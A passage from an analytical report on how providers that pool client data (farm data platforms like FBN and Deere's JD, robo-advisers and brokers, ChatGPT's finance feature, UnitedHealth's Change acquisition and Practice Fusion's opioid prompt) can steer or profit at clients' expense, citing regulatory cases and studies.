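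Many farmers have the most to lose if their landlord sees their data, since tenants work about 40% of American farmland. If better planting advice raises a tenant's profit by $30 an acre, a landlord who sees the figures can ask for up to $30 an acre more in rent when the lease ends, although he did nothing to earn the increase. A neighbour who sees both the yield and the fertiliser figures can also work out the tenant's profit and offer the landlord a higher rent for the same field. Without the data, he could only look over the fence and guess the yield. Thatcher saw a related problem in 2014, when seed companies often sent a farmer's planting prescription to the local dealer, who might be bidding against that farmer for land.

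Even when the provider does nothing wrong, pooling data can also hurt good farmers. If the provider learns a successful method from one farm and recommends it to a neighbouring one, the first farmer has helped a competitor, and larger harvests across farms may lower the crop's price. Barocas and colleagues cite a 2016 study of Nebraska farmers in which 44% were comfortable sharing their data with university researchers and only 13% with their neighbours.

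Their paper is an unfinished draft, and it explains how farmers could lose money but doesn't measure whether they have. It also doesn't assume that farmers deserve all the gains. If everyone's costs fall, shoppers may get cheaper food. But the paper gives a good reason to treat privacy in farming as partly a matter of money, because a farmer who keeps his yields secret protects his position in the next negotiation.

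In 2020, a partnership between Tillable and the Climate Corporation caused alarm. Tillable was a farmland rental start-up, and Climate held yield histories for millions of acres. Those histories would be very useful to a business that arranges leases and to the landlords it serves. According to Kelloway, concerns about data privacy and price discrimination led Tillable to cut its ties with Climate. Tillable denied all the allegations of price discrimination. Kelloway cites no evidence that Climate passed farm records to Tillable or that any farmer's rent rose because of the partnership.

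The dispute shows that suspicion alone can end a data partnership, which is some evidence that providers have to worry about clients leaving. It is weaker evidence that clients can detect misuse, because the farmers were reacting to a partnership they knew about. They would have had less information to act on if one company had owned both businesses.

### A farmers' network that also sells and lends

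Farmers Business Network (FBN), which reported the zone pricing in seed, has brought advice, sales and credit under one owner. Its businesses include farm supplies, loans, insurance, brokerage and advice on selling crops.

Farmers Business Network (FBN) makes useful price comparisons from members' invoices, but they rest on less data than it may seem. For its 2024 report on farm chemicals, FBN examined more than 2,400 prices from 33 states, covering more than 120 products. That is an average of about 20 prices per product, or less than one per state, although popular products presumably had more. To use the online price tool, a member must upload an invoice for chemicals bought from a seller other than FBN. The invoice helps other members see market prices, but it also shows FBN, which runs its own marketplace, what its competitors charge.

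Farmers Business Network (FBN) promises to keep members' data from seed and input companies, but the promise does not cover its own affiliate, FBN Inputs, which sells farm inputs. FBN's privacy policy lets it share a member's data among its affiliates, including for products it thinks may interest the member.

The same policy allows FBN to use the data to "tailor recommendations and offers" to each member, to judge whether he qualifies for credit, and to collect debts. An offer normally includes a price, and the list of permitted uses has no exception for pricing like the one in FieldView's policy. An earlier version of the terms, quoted by Precision Farming Dealer, allowed FBN to anonymise members' data and use them to enhance the value it provided. The current terms also let it "commercially exploit" the data. These terms leave FBN room to charge a member more because of his records, and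 he would find it hard to discover if it did. They are not evidence that FBN has done so.

A member who suspected Farmers Business Network of unfair pricing would also find it hard to do anything about it. The company requires members to take disputes to private arbitration individually, with no class actions. Where the law allows, it limits its liability to $100 or the amount the member paid it in the previous year, whichever is greater. A member who had uploaded invoices but bought nothing could claim at most $100. Evidence of unfair pricing usually comes from comparing many customers, so requiring members to bring cases alone protects the company particularly well against this kind of claim.

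FBN's assistant, Norm, raises the separate problem of steering. FBN advertises Norm as an "AI Ag Advisor", but under the *Terms and Conditions of Using Norm*, Norm's answers are for general education only, and members should disregard any specific product recommendation or comparison. The terms describe Norm as a test version that cannot judge whether its statements are true, and they advise members to consult a local agronomist. They also exclude its use in eight states, including California.

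Norm's answers may draw on information from FBN's suppliers as well as on public sources and members' submissions. The terms don't commit FBN to telling a farmer when an answer about a fungicide, for example, relies on material from its manufacturer. An assistant's advice can favor suppliers' products without anyone intending it, because suppliers write more about their own products than about cheaper alternatives. The instruction to ignore product recommendations protects FBN legally, but a farmer who asks what to spray on his soybeans is likely to use the answer.

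FBN advises members not to give Norm sensitive personal information, including financial details. FBN may use what they type to improve Norm and for anything else its privacy policy allows. If an answer from Norm conflicts with FBN's terms or policies, the terms and policies prevail. So a farmer who asks Norm whether FBN will use his invoices to set his prices can't hold the company to a reassuring answer.

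### Deere's assistant

John Deere introduced its own assistant, JD, at the end of August 2026 and began releasing it to some American farmers on 1 September. Deere planned a wide release for mid-November, according to a report by Taiwan's 商傳媒, *約翰迪爾推 AI 助理 JD 整合農場數據助農民精準耕作* (2026). JD works inside Operations Center, the platform where Deere's customers keep their machine and field data, and costs nothing extra.

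JD can use planting records, combine yields, fuel consumption, equipment manuals, weed maps from a sprayer's cameras, and any data the farmer has loaded from other makers' machines. *John Deere Launches 'JD' AI Assistant to Unlock Farm Data Insights* (Reichenberger, 2026) reports that when somebody at the launch asked why one field had more weeds than usual, JD listed five possible reasons based on several years of records. Deere would not name the language model behind JD or the company that supplies it. When data are missing, JD asks the farmer for them instead of guessing, according to 商傳媒. This makes the advice more reliable and also gets the farmer to hand over more data.

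Deere presents JD as learning within one farm. It told reporters that it would use the data JD collects on a farm to improve that farm's results, would not use the data to train JD or any other AI system, and would not show the data to anyone without the farmer's approval. This is a stronger promise than FBN makes about Norm. If Deere keeps it, the pattern in one farm's records will not reach a competitor through JD.

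But Deere also learns from its customers in other ways. In its data statement, updated in April before JD's launch, the company reserves the right to combine customers' anonymised data, develop products with what it learns from them, and target its marketing to each customer's activity and location (John Deere, 2026). It can do all of this without training an AI system on the data. According to the statement, Deere's finance company can also keep reading data from a farmer's machine during a lease or loan, whatever settings the farmer chooses, and can turn the connection back on, if the agreement permits it.

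John Deere's *Your Farm. Your Data. Your Call* sets out a ten-point pledge. Deere promises not to sell farm data or use them to trade or speculate in crops, which settles, at least on paper, the question its representative left open for Marshall in 2014. Farmers can stop sharing data with third parties at any time, but this does not cover sharing with Deere's own businesses. Deere also commits to using the data only as its agreements and policies describe and to announcing changes before they take effect, though farmers may have no right to keep the old policy if the new one is worse.

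None of the ten points deals with the prices Deere charges for machines, parts, repairs or loans. A company that knows how many hours a tractor has run and that the harvest starts on Monday knows a lot about how badly the owner needs a spare part. There is no report that Deere has used such data to set the price of parts. As Constantin (2026) noted in *John Deere launches JD, an AI assistant*, the European Union's Data Act forbids a manufacturer to use such data to work out what a farm is worth, and the pledge has no similar rule.

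Deere's restraint matters more because of its market position. According to figures from the campaign group Farm Action, cited in *John Deere dominates farm machinery* (Cross, 2026), the company accounts for nearly 35% of American farm machinery sales, and a larger share for large tractors and combines. In July 2026 it reached a proposed settlement with the Federal Trade Commission and five states, which had accused it of restricting access to repair tools, software and parts. A farmer who owns several Deere machines and dislikes the company's data policy cannot easily switch to another manufacturer.

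### What the voluntary rules leave open

American farm groups chose to deal with these problems by agreement. In early 2014 the Farm Bureau brought together six other farm organisations and six companies, including Monsanto, Deere and DuPont Pioneer, and they drew up 13 principles on privacy and security. By October 2015, 35 groups had endorsed them. Hurst, who took part in the talks, told Congress that farmers preferred agreement to regulation because rules might deter innovation and the market would correct problems if farmers had "an equal footing with agribusinesses".

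The principles limit when a company can pass farm data to outsiders. A company may not sell or disclose a farm's data to a third party unless that party agrees to be bound by the same terms, according to *ag industry releases core principles* (2014). The company must also tell farmers about a planned sale and let them opt out or have their data removed first, according to Ohio State University. However, this rule covers only "non-aggregated" data, so it does not apply to what a provider learns by combining data from thousands of farms. Farmers' right to retrieve their data also excludes whatever the company has anonymised or aggregated. The rule on sales does not stop a company that sells seed from using the data itself.

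The groups created a certificate, now called Ag Data Transparent, to help farmers compare contracts, which Hurst said typically ran to more than 30 pages. A company answers ten questions and links each answer to the relevant part of its contract. An administrator then checks the answers against the documents and awards a seal. The questions, which Barocas and colleagues list in full, include whether the farmer can retrieve and delete his original data, whether the company will get his consent before giving other companies access, and what happens if the company is sold.

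None of the ten questions covers whether the provider uses the data to set its own prices, trade in crops, or compete with its customers for land. FBN and Deere's Operations Center both hold the certificate, according to *What is Ag Data Transparent?*. In the process Hurst described, the administrator reviews what the company has written but does not inspect its databases or price lists. A provider could therefore earn the seal with a contract that allows personal pricing, as long as it answered the ten questions accurately. It could also break a promise in a good contract without the review catching it.

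The certificate can still help, because a company that has to link its answers to its contract will find it harder to advertise terms that differ from the ones farmers sign, which was Thatcher's complaint in 2014. The organisers also discussed making companies follow some of the principles to get the seal, but Barocas and colleagues found that the seal prohibited nothing and required only disclosure. They doubt that disclosure gives farmers much power, because a few large firms dominate the market and offer contracts that nobody can negotiate. Hurst's case for leaving the matter to the market depended on farmers and companies bargaining as equals. One of the farm groups' other projects, a data store that farmers would govern themselves, was meant to make the two sides more equal.

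## What do robo-advisers and brokers show?

The evidence from farming is mostly contract terms and suspicions. Finance offers more evidence, because regulators can demand a firm's internal analyses and researchers have obtained records of individual trades. The regulators' cases show robo-advisers steering clients toward options that made money for the firm. The trading records are closer to what farmers feared, since they suggest that stockbrokers used what they learned from some clients to help others profit at those clients' expense.

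A *robo-adviser* is a service that uses software to manage investments. The client answers questions about her goals, when she will need the money and how much risk she can stand. The software picks a mix of funds for her, usually exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold many stocks or bonds and trade like a single share. It then buys and sells to keep the mix steady. Many providers charge a yearly percentage of the account. A provider that charges little or nothing has to earn money in other ways, for instance by choosing its own funds, which carry their own fees, or by lending out clients' cash.

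### The cost of a free account

Charles Schwab, a large American brokerage firm, launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015 without an advisory fee. Instead, Schwab put a fixed percentage of the accounts into cash and deposited it with its own bank, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

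The software kept the mix steady, so the bank's deposits grew whenever the market rose. For example, if a client has $90,000 in funds and $10,000 in cash, cash is 10% of her account. If the funds rise to $110,000, the software sells $2,000 worth and moves the money to the bank to bring cash back to 10%.

Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash, and it advertised the service as having no hidden fees. But according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would cause clients to earn less for the same risk. Gurbir Grewal, enforcement director at the Commission, which regulates American investment firms, said the amount of cash was "decided by how much money the company wanted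 to make".

How much the cash cost a client depends on what it would otherwise have earned. Suppose she has $100,000 with 10% in cash, the cash pays 0.5% a year, and the funds earn 6%. Her $10,000 in cash earns $50 instead of $600, so it costs her $550 a year. She gives up part of that in exchange for safety, since in a year when the funds fell by 10% the cash would save her $1,050. Short-term government bonds are about as safe as cash and make a fairer comparison. If they pay 2%, the cash costs her $150 a year. If the bank lends her cash at 3%, it earns $250 after paying her interest, as much as an adviser would earn by charging 0.25% on her whole account.

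On the same assumptions, her gain for the year would be:

| Account | Gain on $100,000 |
|---|---|
| No fee, 10% in cash | $5,450 |
| 0.25% fee, everything in the funds | $5,750 |
| 0.25% fee, 10% in short-term bonds | $5,350 |

The free account costs a client $300 a year if she wanted all her money invested. If she wanted a tenth of it somewhere safe, the free account leaves her $100 better off than paying the fee, though the fee is cheaper for her too once cash exceeds about 17% of the account. So an account like Schwab's could be a reasonable bargain for some clients, but they needed to know that the cash was how they paid for the service.

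The three Schwab subsidiaries settled without admitting or denying the findings. They gave up $45.9 million and paid $5.6 million in interest on it, plus a $135 million penalty. The total of about $187 million was to go to harmed clients. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* (2022) says that the charges concerned disclosures from 2015 to 2018 and that the company had addressed the problems years earlier. The company also defended the design, saying that the service aimed at "competitive returns across different market environments" and could help clients through volatile periods, as quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*.

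Clients had also brought a class action, alleging that the cash had cost them as much as $500 million in missed gains. A federal judge dismissed it in June 2022 because a statute on securities class actions prevented the court from hearing it, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*. So the court never tested the $500 million figure.

SoFi, an American financial technology company, used its clients' money to help launch two of its own ETFs. On April 12, 2019, its robo-adviser sold other companies' ETFs in about 20,000 client accounts and put the proceeds into the new funds. According to the SEC (2021), SoFi wanted a large investment on the funds' second day of trading to make them easier to trade and more attractive to the market. It also wanted to show that the SoFi brand offered more products. SoFi did not tell clients about either aim, or that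 it preferred its own funds and had a financial interest in them.

SoFi disclosed that portfolios could include ETFs from an affiliate. But by then its investment committee had already approved the switch, and it had not considered any other outside funds as replacements, according to another commentary on JD Supra. Selling the old funds also left many clients with tax consequences that SoFi had not considered. A client who had gained $1,000 on those funds and paid tax at 15% would have owed $150 for a change she hadn't asked for. SoFi paid a $300,000 penalty, about $15 per account, without admitting or denying the findings.

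Schwab and SoFi steered clients with poor disclosure, but neither case shows a provider using what it learned across clients against them. Schwab could have set the same cash percentage for its first client, before it had learned anything from others. SoFi needed thousands of clients, but only so that their combined money would be enough to launch a fund.

### Brokers who see the orders

Stockbrokers are a closer comparison because they learn something valuable from their clients' orders. A fund that has to sell a lot of stock usually spreads the sale over several days, since selling everything at once would push the price down. A broker that handles the early orders can guess that more are coming. If it tells other clients, they can sell the stock immediately, wait for the fund's remaining orders to lower the price, and then buy it back more cheaply. The fund gets less for its remaining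 shares. Economists call this predatory trading.

A broker could also help the fund by using the same information to find clients who want to buy. Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues (2018), in *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage*, studied which happens more often. They used trades from 1999 to 2014 collected by Ancerno, a company that measures trading costs for large investors. The records linked each trade to an investment manager and a broker, both identified only by codes.

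The researchers looked for managers who sold unusually heavily for at least five days in a row. The sale had to involve at least ten stocks and make up a noticeable share of the trading in each. They found 385 such "fire sales", which averaged $377 million across 22 stocks. Prices fell by almost 1% over the first five days and recovered within about twenty. The recovery indicates that most of these managers were selling because they needed the cash, since a lasting fall would have suggested bad news about the companies.

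A selling fund used 29 brokers on average, but usually only one or two of them handled enough of its orders to notice what the fund was doing. Barbon and colleagues called a broker "aware" if the fund's sales of a stock through that broker exceeded 2% of the stock's average daily trading. They subtracted the probability that another client bought the same stock through the broker from the probability that the client sold it. This difference was 11 to 20 percentage points higher at aware brokers than at the others. There was little sign that aware brokers also brought in more buyers.

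The brokers' most valuable clients were the most likely to join the selling. The difference between selling and buying was 2.1% for the tenth of clients who brought an aware broker the most business, and 1% for the tenth who brought the least. Even the best clients usually stayed out of any given stock on any given day, but 30% of the managers who joined in at all did so in more than ten fire sales. Hedge funds showed the pattern most clearly.

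### What the leaks were worth

The best clients of aware brokers earned an average of about 0.25% on their trades over the ten days. That average includes clients who did not join the selling. Clients who joined it earned an average of $280,449 per fire sale, on positions of about $10 million.

This cost the selling funds money. On the fifth day, the price was down about 1.05% when at least one broker was aware and about 0.75% when none was, so the fall was 40% larger with an aware broker. Based on the prices the funds received, the extra cost was between 0.14% and 0.36% of the amount sold, depending on the starting price used for comparison. For an average fire sale of $377 million, that is $0.5 million to $1.4 million. The estimate is rough because only 29 of the 385 fire sales had no aware broker, and one of the three measures of the cost was not statistically significant.

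An aware broker earned about $40,000 in immediate commissions per fire sale from its best clients' predatory trades. Over the next two years, these clients also paid it higher commissions per dollar traded than other clients did. This is a plausible motive for leaking, though $40,000 and some goodwill from other clients are small gains compared with the million dollars a leak costs one client.

A broker has some reason to protect clients it wants to keep. Barbon and colleagues found less predatory trading when the fund in trouble was one of the broker's best clients. With other clients, the broker ran little risk of getting caught. More than 60% of the victims were preyed on only once in the data, and those preyed on more than twice went an average of almost three years between occasions. A fund manager who got a poor price would have had trouble telling a leak from bad luck, as would the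 farmer who gets a high quote for seed.

### Could something else explain the pattern?

Barbon and colleagues inferred the leaks from who traded, when, and through which broker. Nobody observed a broker passing on a tip, so the researchers had to rule out other reasons why clients of the same broker might sell the same stocks.

A shared reaction to public news does not seem to explain the pattern. It remained when the researchers compared clients trading the same stock on the same day through different brokers, which holds public news about the stock constant. It also remained when they excluded recessions, the days around earnings announcements and analysts' downgrades, and stocks that had received bad press. Within ten days, the sellers also bought back 30 to 42% of what they had sold, which investors who had lost faith in a company would be unlikely to do.

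The broker might also have recommended selling the stocks, with the large fund and the smaller sellers all following its advice. To test this, the researchers used a scandal over illegal late trading that broke in September 2003. Investors withdrew money from the 27 fund families involved, which lost about 14% of their capital within a year. The scandal, not a broker's recommendation, forced these funds to sell. After it broke, other managers became about six percentage points more likely to sell the same stock on the same day through the same broker as one of these funds. The public knew about the withdrawals, but only the funds' brokers knew which stocks they were selling and when.

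A more innocent explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the broker was looking for a buyer. To sell a large block of shares, a broker has to tell somebody it is for sale, and that person may sell instead. Barbon and colleagues accept that a broker could defend itself this way, though they consider leaking an order for an indirect benefit a breach of the broker's duty to the client. The lack of extra buyers at aware brokers counts against this defence, but it can't show what any particular broker intended.

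*The Relevance of Broker Networks for Information Diffusion in the Stock Market* (Di Maggio, Franzoni and colleagues, 2017) provides stronger evidence. It examines large, profitable trades by hedge funds, which probably had information that other investors lacked. Other investors tended to make the same trade through the same broker while it was still carrying out the hedge fund's order, and they began to reverse their trades after about two weeks. But when the investor behind the large trade belonged to the same institution as the broker, other investors did not copy the trade. A broker has to look for buyers and sellers whoever the client is, so ordinary searching should have led to copying in both cases. Brokers could apparently keep an order quiet when it came from their own institution.

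The researchers found a similar pattern around activist investors, who buy a large stake in a company to press it to change. In the years studied, an activist had ten days after reaching a 5% stake to report it to the SEC. Until then, hardly anyone except the activist's broker knew about the purchases. The broker's other clients were more likely to buy the company's stock just before the report. In a summary under the same title, Di Maggio (2019) adds that this was true only of the best clients. Less lucrative clients tended to sell during those days and missed the gain.

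The same study comes closer to measuring the value of seeing many clients' orders. More "central" brokers hold a pivotal place in the network of trading relationships and see more of what informed investors do. Trades through the most central brokers outperformed those through the least central by about 0.4% a month, after adjusting for common sources of risk. The advantage held when the researchers compared trades by the same manager in the same stock at about the same time, so it isn't simply due to better managers choosing central brokers. In the published version, Di Maggio, Franzoni and colleagues (2019) estimate that returns from imitating informed trades were twice the imitators' normal trading performance.

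The hedge funds may not have minded being copied. Those that had made informed trades were more likely to follow other investors' trades later, and Di Maggio calculates that these future tips were worth more than the losses from being copied. He compares the arrangement to a club whose rules the brokers enforce. Members may gain from the leaks on balance, but smaller clients who bring in little commission get few tips in return. The comparison also fits funds in fire sales less well, because they lost money when they could least afford it and only 40% of them had ever acted as predators.

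These studies give good evidence that brokers passed on what they learned from clients, and fairly good evidence that this hurt some of them. They are weaker evidence about cross-client knowledge in the strict sense, because a broker can learn of a fire sale from one fund's orders and needs other clients mainly to pass the tip to. The advantage of central brokers fits the idea that seeing many clients' orders is more useful, but the study does not show how much of that advantage comes from combining the orders. The data end in 2014 and concern brokers and large institutions. No comparable study shows a robo-adviser or an AI assistant doing the same to ordinary savers.

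### A rule that went beyond disclosure

In July 2023 the SEC voted 3–2 to propose rules on conflicts of interest in the software that investment firms use with their clients (Powell, *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*, 2023). The proposal covered both brokers and investment advisers, and technologies from machine learning to natural language processing.

American advisers already had to disclose their conflicts of interest, a duty the Supreme Court recognised in *SEC v. Capital Gains* in 1963. The rules proposed in the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have required firms to "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of" certain conflicts. Firms would also have needed written policies for doing so, according to Tang and Schmieder's *SEC Proposes Rules to Address Conflicts of Interests* (2023).

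Under a disclosure rule, a firm with an account like Schwab's can go on setting the cash percentage to suit its bank, provided it tells clients clearly. To eliminate the conflict, it could deposit the cash with an unrelated bank that pays the firm nothing. To neutralise the effect, it could keep its own bank but set the percentage by a method that ignores the bank's profits, and test whether the results still favoured the bank. Either approach would protect a client who never read the disclosure.

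Investment firms objected to the work this would involve. In *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI*, the law firm Dechert expected "extensive governance and testing regimes" and a significant expansion of firms' existing duties. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The institute wanted the SEC to withdraw or substantially revise the proposal, and argued that regulation should not stifle innovation or limit the choice of products.

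The Schwab and SoFi cases give the objectors some support, since the SEC dealt with both under a 1940 law. But it charged the firms over what they had failed to tell clients. If Schwab had explained the cash and its cost plainly, the SEC would have had a much weaker case, although clients would have earned the same returns unless they read the explanation and left. The proposal would have mattered most for conflicts that a firm discloses properly and continues to profit from.

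The proposal would have done less about the leaks that Barbon and colleagues studied, because it dealt with the technology that firms use to interact with investors, and a broker can leak an order by telephone.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, together with 13 others from the previous administration. freewritings.law (2025) described the proposal as "extremely controversial". In its withdrawal notice (2025), the SEC said that it did not intend to issue final rules and that any future action would start with a new proposal. The older duties on conflicts of interest still apply to registered advisers and brokers.

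### ChatGPT and the bank account

OpenAI says that ChatGPT is neither a robo-adviser nor a broker. In May 2026 the company began letting American Pro subscribers connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT. It extended the feature to Plus subscribers in June and has since opened it to Free and Go users. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and other money matters.

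Users connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks, and the service supported more than 12,000 financial institutions at launch. ChatGPT can then see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. Users can separately connect their credit report from Experian, a credit bureau, and upload pay stubs and other documents to get a tax estimate. They can also tell ChatGPT about things that aren't in bank records, such as money they owe their parents, and it can save these as "financial memories".

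The advice can be specific. In OpenAI's demonstration, ChatGPT examines several months of spending by someone earning $110,000 a year. It tells the user to cap restaurant spending at $450 a month and shopping at $300, and to move $500 a month into savings automatically. ChatGPT cannot move money, trade or pay bills itself through this feature.

According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the assistant is "not a fiduciary, registered investment adviser, broker-dealer, tax preparer, or law firm". Its answers are for information and planning only, and users remain responsible for their decisions. Farmers Business Network has a similar disclaimer for Norm. A user who has connected all her accounts and received a monthly plan may well treat it as advice, whatever the disclaimer's legal effect.

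According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT can help users think about moving idle cash into an account that pays more. Schwab had a reason not to have its software suggest this, because its bank profited from the cash. OpenAI has not announced any arrangement that would pay it based on where users keep their savings.

Subscriptions pay for part of the service, and advertising may pay for more of it as the service reaches people who don't subscribe. PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, reported that Pro users saw no advertisements at launch but that the Free and Go plans carry them. It also noted that OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether connected financial data could affect which advertisements a user sees. OpenAI's help page for the feature, which now covers the Free and Go plans, doesn't mention advertising either. A lender would pay well to reach people who have expensive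 credit card debt and have just been paid, and ChatGPT can now identify them. There is no evidence that OpenAI uses the data this way.

The company's plans for partners could create a more direct conflict. OpenAI wants users to be able to get a credit card recommendation and then apply for the card inside ChatGPT, with help from the financial software company Intuit. It has not said whether anyone would pay it when a user applies. If some card issuers paid it more than others, OpenAI would have a reason to steer users toward their cards. More than 50 finance professionals helped OpenAI evaluate the service, and the default model at launch scored 79 out of 100 on the resulting test. OpenAI describes the test as measuring the quality and accuracy of answers, which is different from checking whether recommendations favor a partner.

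OpenAI applies its general ChatGPT training rules to conversations about a user's finances. If her settings allow it, those conversations can help train models that serve everyone, and she can change the settings at any time. OpenAI does not say separately whether it may train on transactions that ChatGPT collects from her bank but never discusses with her. Neither document rules out combining many users' financial data for purposes other than training, such as studying which offers people with similar debts accept.

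A user who disconnects a bank account can expect OpenAI to delete the synced data within 30 days. What ChatGPT wrote about the account stays in her past conversations, which she has to delete separately, along with any financial memories. If she deletes a tax document, ChatGPT keeps the estimate it made from that document.

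## What has happened in health care?

Health care has several kinds of client, and their interests often conflict. Patients ask software about their symptoms, doctors keep records in programs that also suggest treatments, hospitals send their bills through electronic networks, and insurers use software to decide what to pay. One company may serve several of them. If it helps an insurer pay less, a hospital earns less or a patient pays the difference.

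### An insurer buys its rivals' claims processor

UnitedHealth Group owns the largest commercial health insurer in the United States, UnitedHealthcare, which covers about 50 million people. It also owns Optum, which sells software and services to other insurers. In January 2021 UnitedHealth agreed to buy Change Healthcare for about $13 billion. Change ran the country's largest clearinghouse, a network that carries claims from doctors and hospitals to insurers and returns the insurers' decisions. Change handled claims for UnitedHealthcare's rivals, so buying it would expand UnitedHealth's role as both a competitor and a supplier to other insurers.

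A claim shows the patient's diagnosis, her employer's health plan and what the doctor billed. Once the insurer has processed it, it can also show the insurer's negotiated discount and the rules the insurer applied. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022), an insurer could use such data to learn which employers have the healthiest workers, or how a rival decides what to pay.

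Change's contracts often let it use claims data for other purposes. It had these rights over about half the data in its clearinghouse, or a quarter of all commercial claims data in the country. For many of UnitedHealthcare's main rivals, the share was 12 to 21%.

The Justice Department, New York and Minnesota sued to stop the merger in February 2022, arguing that Optum would pass rivals' data, or lessons drawn from them, to UnitedHealthcare. For example, a rival might find that a new rule for checking back surgery claims saves $10 million a year. If UnitedHealthcare can spot the rule in the claims and copy it within months, the rival gains less from its discovery and has less reason to look for another. On this theory, competition could suffer even if UnitedHealth never used the data, because its rivals would expect it to.

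Judge Carl Nichols allowed the merger in September 2022, after a trial. He accepted that UnitedHealth had some incentive to use rivals' data to help its own insurer, but found that it had a stronger incentive to protect that data. Optum earned about $63 billion a year from outside customers, roughly 40% of its revenue, and might lose that business if those customers stopped trusting it.

Nichols also relied on UnitedHealth's *information barriers*, the rules and technical controls that keep one part of a firm from seeing another part's information. The company's general policy dated from 2007. In May 2022, three months after the government sued, it added a policy barring staff from using outside customers' sensitive data to benefit competing parts of the group. Optum's contracts also required it to protect the data and typically allowed insurers to audit its safeguards.

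Optum already held similar data, because about 220 of the country's 230 insurers were customers of its software unit, OptumInsight. Nichols treated this as a natural experiment and found no evidence that Optum had ever passed rivals' data to UnitedHealthcare. He faulted the government's expert for not measuring how much new information the merger would add.

The government had little evidence that rivals would invest less. Employees of Cigna, Aetna and Anthem testified that their companies would keep innovating. A former Cigna employee expected Cigna to be more careful about where it put its payment rules, but her concern was ClaimsXten, Change's program for checking claims. UnitedHealth had agreed to sell ClaimsXten to TPG, a private equity firm, for $2.2 billion, and Nichols ordered it to complete the sale.

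The Source on Healthcare's *DOJ's Challenge of the UnitedHealth and Change Healthcare Merger* notes that the government's case rested largely on UnitedHealth's incentives. Those incentives depend on whether anyone would notice misuse of the data. Suppose misuse would earn the company $500 million and getting caught would cost it $5 billion. Misuse would then pay if the chance of getting caught were below 10%. Gautam Gowrisankaran, an economist who testified for the government, argued that few customers would leave because they would never know about the misuse. Nichols called this speculation.

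Yet if misuse is hard to detect, a clean record is weak evidence that none occurred. Much of the evidence for that record came from UnitedHealth's own executives, who testified under oath that they knew of no breach. Nichols found them credible, but an executive may not know what every analyst did with a file. The audit rights are a better safeguard, if insurers use them and can trace what happened to their data.

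The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Jonathan Kanter, said he and his colleagues "respectfully disagree" with the decision (Associated Press, *Judge outlines holes in DOJ suit to stop UnitedHealth deal*, 2022). The government filed a notice of appeal in November 2022 (Applied Antitrust, 2024) but dropped the appeal the next year.

In February 2024 criminals broke into Change's systems, stole data on roughly 190 million people and disrupted payments to doctors and hospitals for weeks. Many doctors and hospitals struggled to redirect their claims to another clearinghouse, which casts doubt on how easily Change's customers could leave. Nichols had described a very competitive market in which many of the vendors that submit claims could easily redirect them. The attack was a failure of security and does not suggest that UnitedHealth spied on its rivals.

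### A prompt paid for by an opioid maker

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. Tens of thousands of doctors and other clinicians used it, in millions of patient visits a month. Drug companies covered part of the cost by paying for prompts that appeared while a doctor was working on a patient's record. A typical prompt used that patient's details to suggest a test or something else the doctor should consider.

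Practice Fusion asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create a prompt about pain, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true. The department's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty* identifies the opioid maker as Purdue Pharma, which sold OxyContin.

Practice Fusion and Purdue had first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse but did not pursue it. By 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses because the public had become more aware of the dangers, and Practice Fusion offered to help Purdue counteract this. Its pitch targeted patients who had never taken opioids and patients on short-acting ones, which were less dangerous than Purdue's extended-release drugs but less profitable.

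A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the prompt would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. Practice Fusion left these figures out of its written proposal and planned to explain them in person. It also included a study in the proposal, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

The prompt encouraged the doctor to assess the patient's pain and then listed possible treatments, including opioids, without guidance on when each was medically appropriate. Purdue's marketing staff helped design the prompt. One of them suggested a box for recording that the doctor had started the patient on an extended-release opioid, hoping it would make the doctor reconsider the patient's treatment later.

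The prompt ran from July 2016 to April 2019 and appeared in nearly 230 million patient visits, according to the Vermont news site VTDigger. Brouwer (2020) reports that there were more than 230 million alerts and that, according to prosecutors, the scheme worked.

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds, and the rest settled civil claims. Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other prompts sponsored by drug companies, but those claims remain allegations.

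The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had switched off a feature for exporting all of a doctor's patient records, so that doctors had to ask the company for them. If so, a doctor who disliked the prompts would have found it harder to move to other software.

Purdue later pleaded guilty to conspiring with Practice Fusion. It was the first drug company convicted over its dealings with a health records company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma LP Pleads Guilty*.

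Practice Fusion was steering doctors on behalf of a third party. The prompt needed only the record of the patient in the room, so the company could have shown it without pooling records. Pooled records did help it sell the prompt, because it could offer to track how many patients across its system started taking extended-release opioids. Like Schwab's investors, the doctors got a free service without knowing how it made money from them. But their patients bore most of the harm, and few of them would have known which software their doctor used.

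### One pricing tool for 700 payers

When a doctor has no contract with a patient's insurer, the two have no agreed price. Insurers used to offer a percentage of what doctors in the area usually charged, typically 80 to 90%. The doctor could take the money and bill the patient for the rest.

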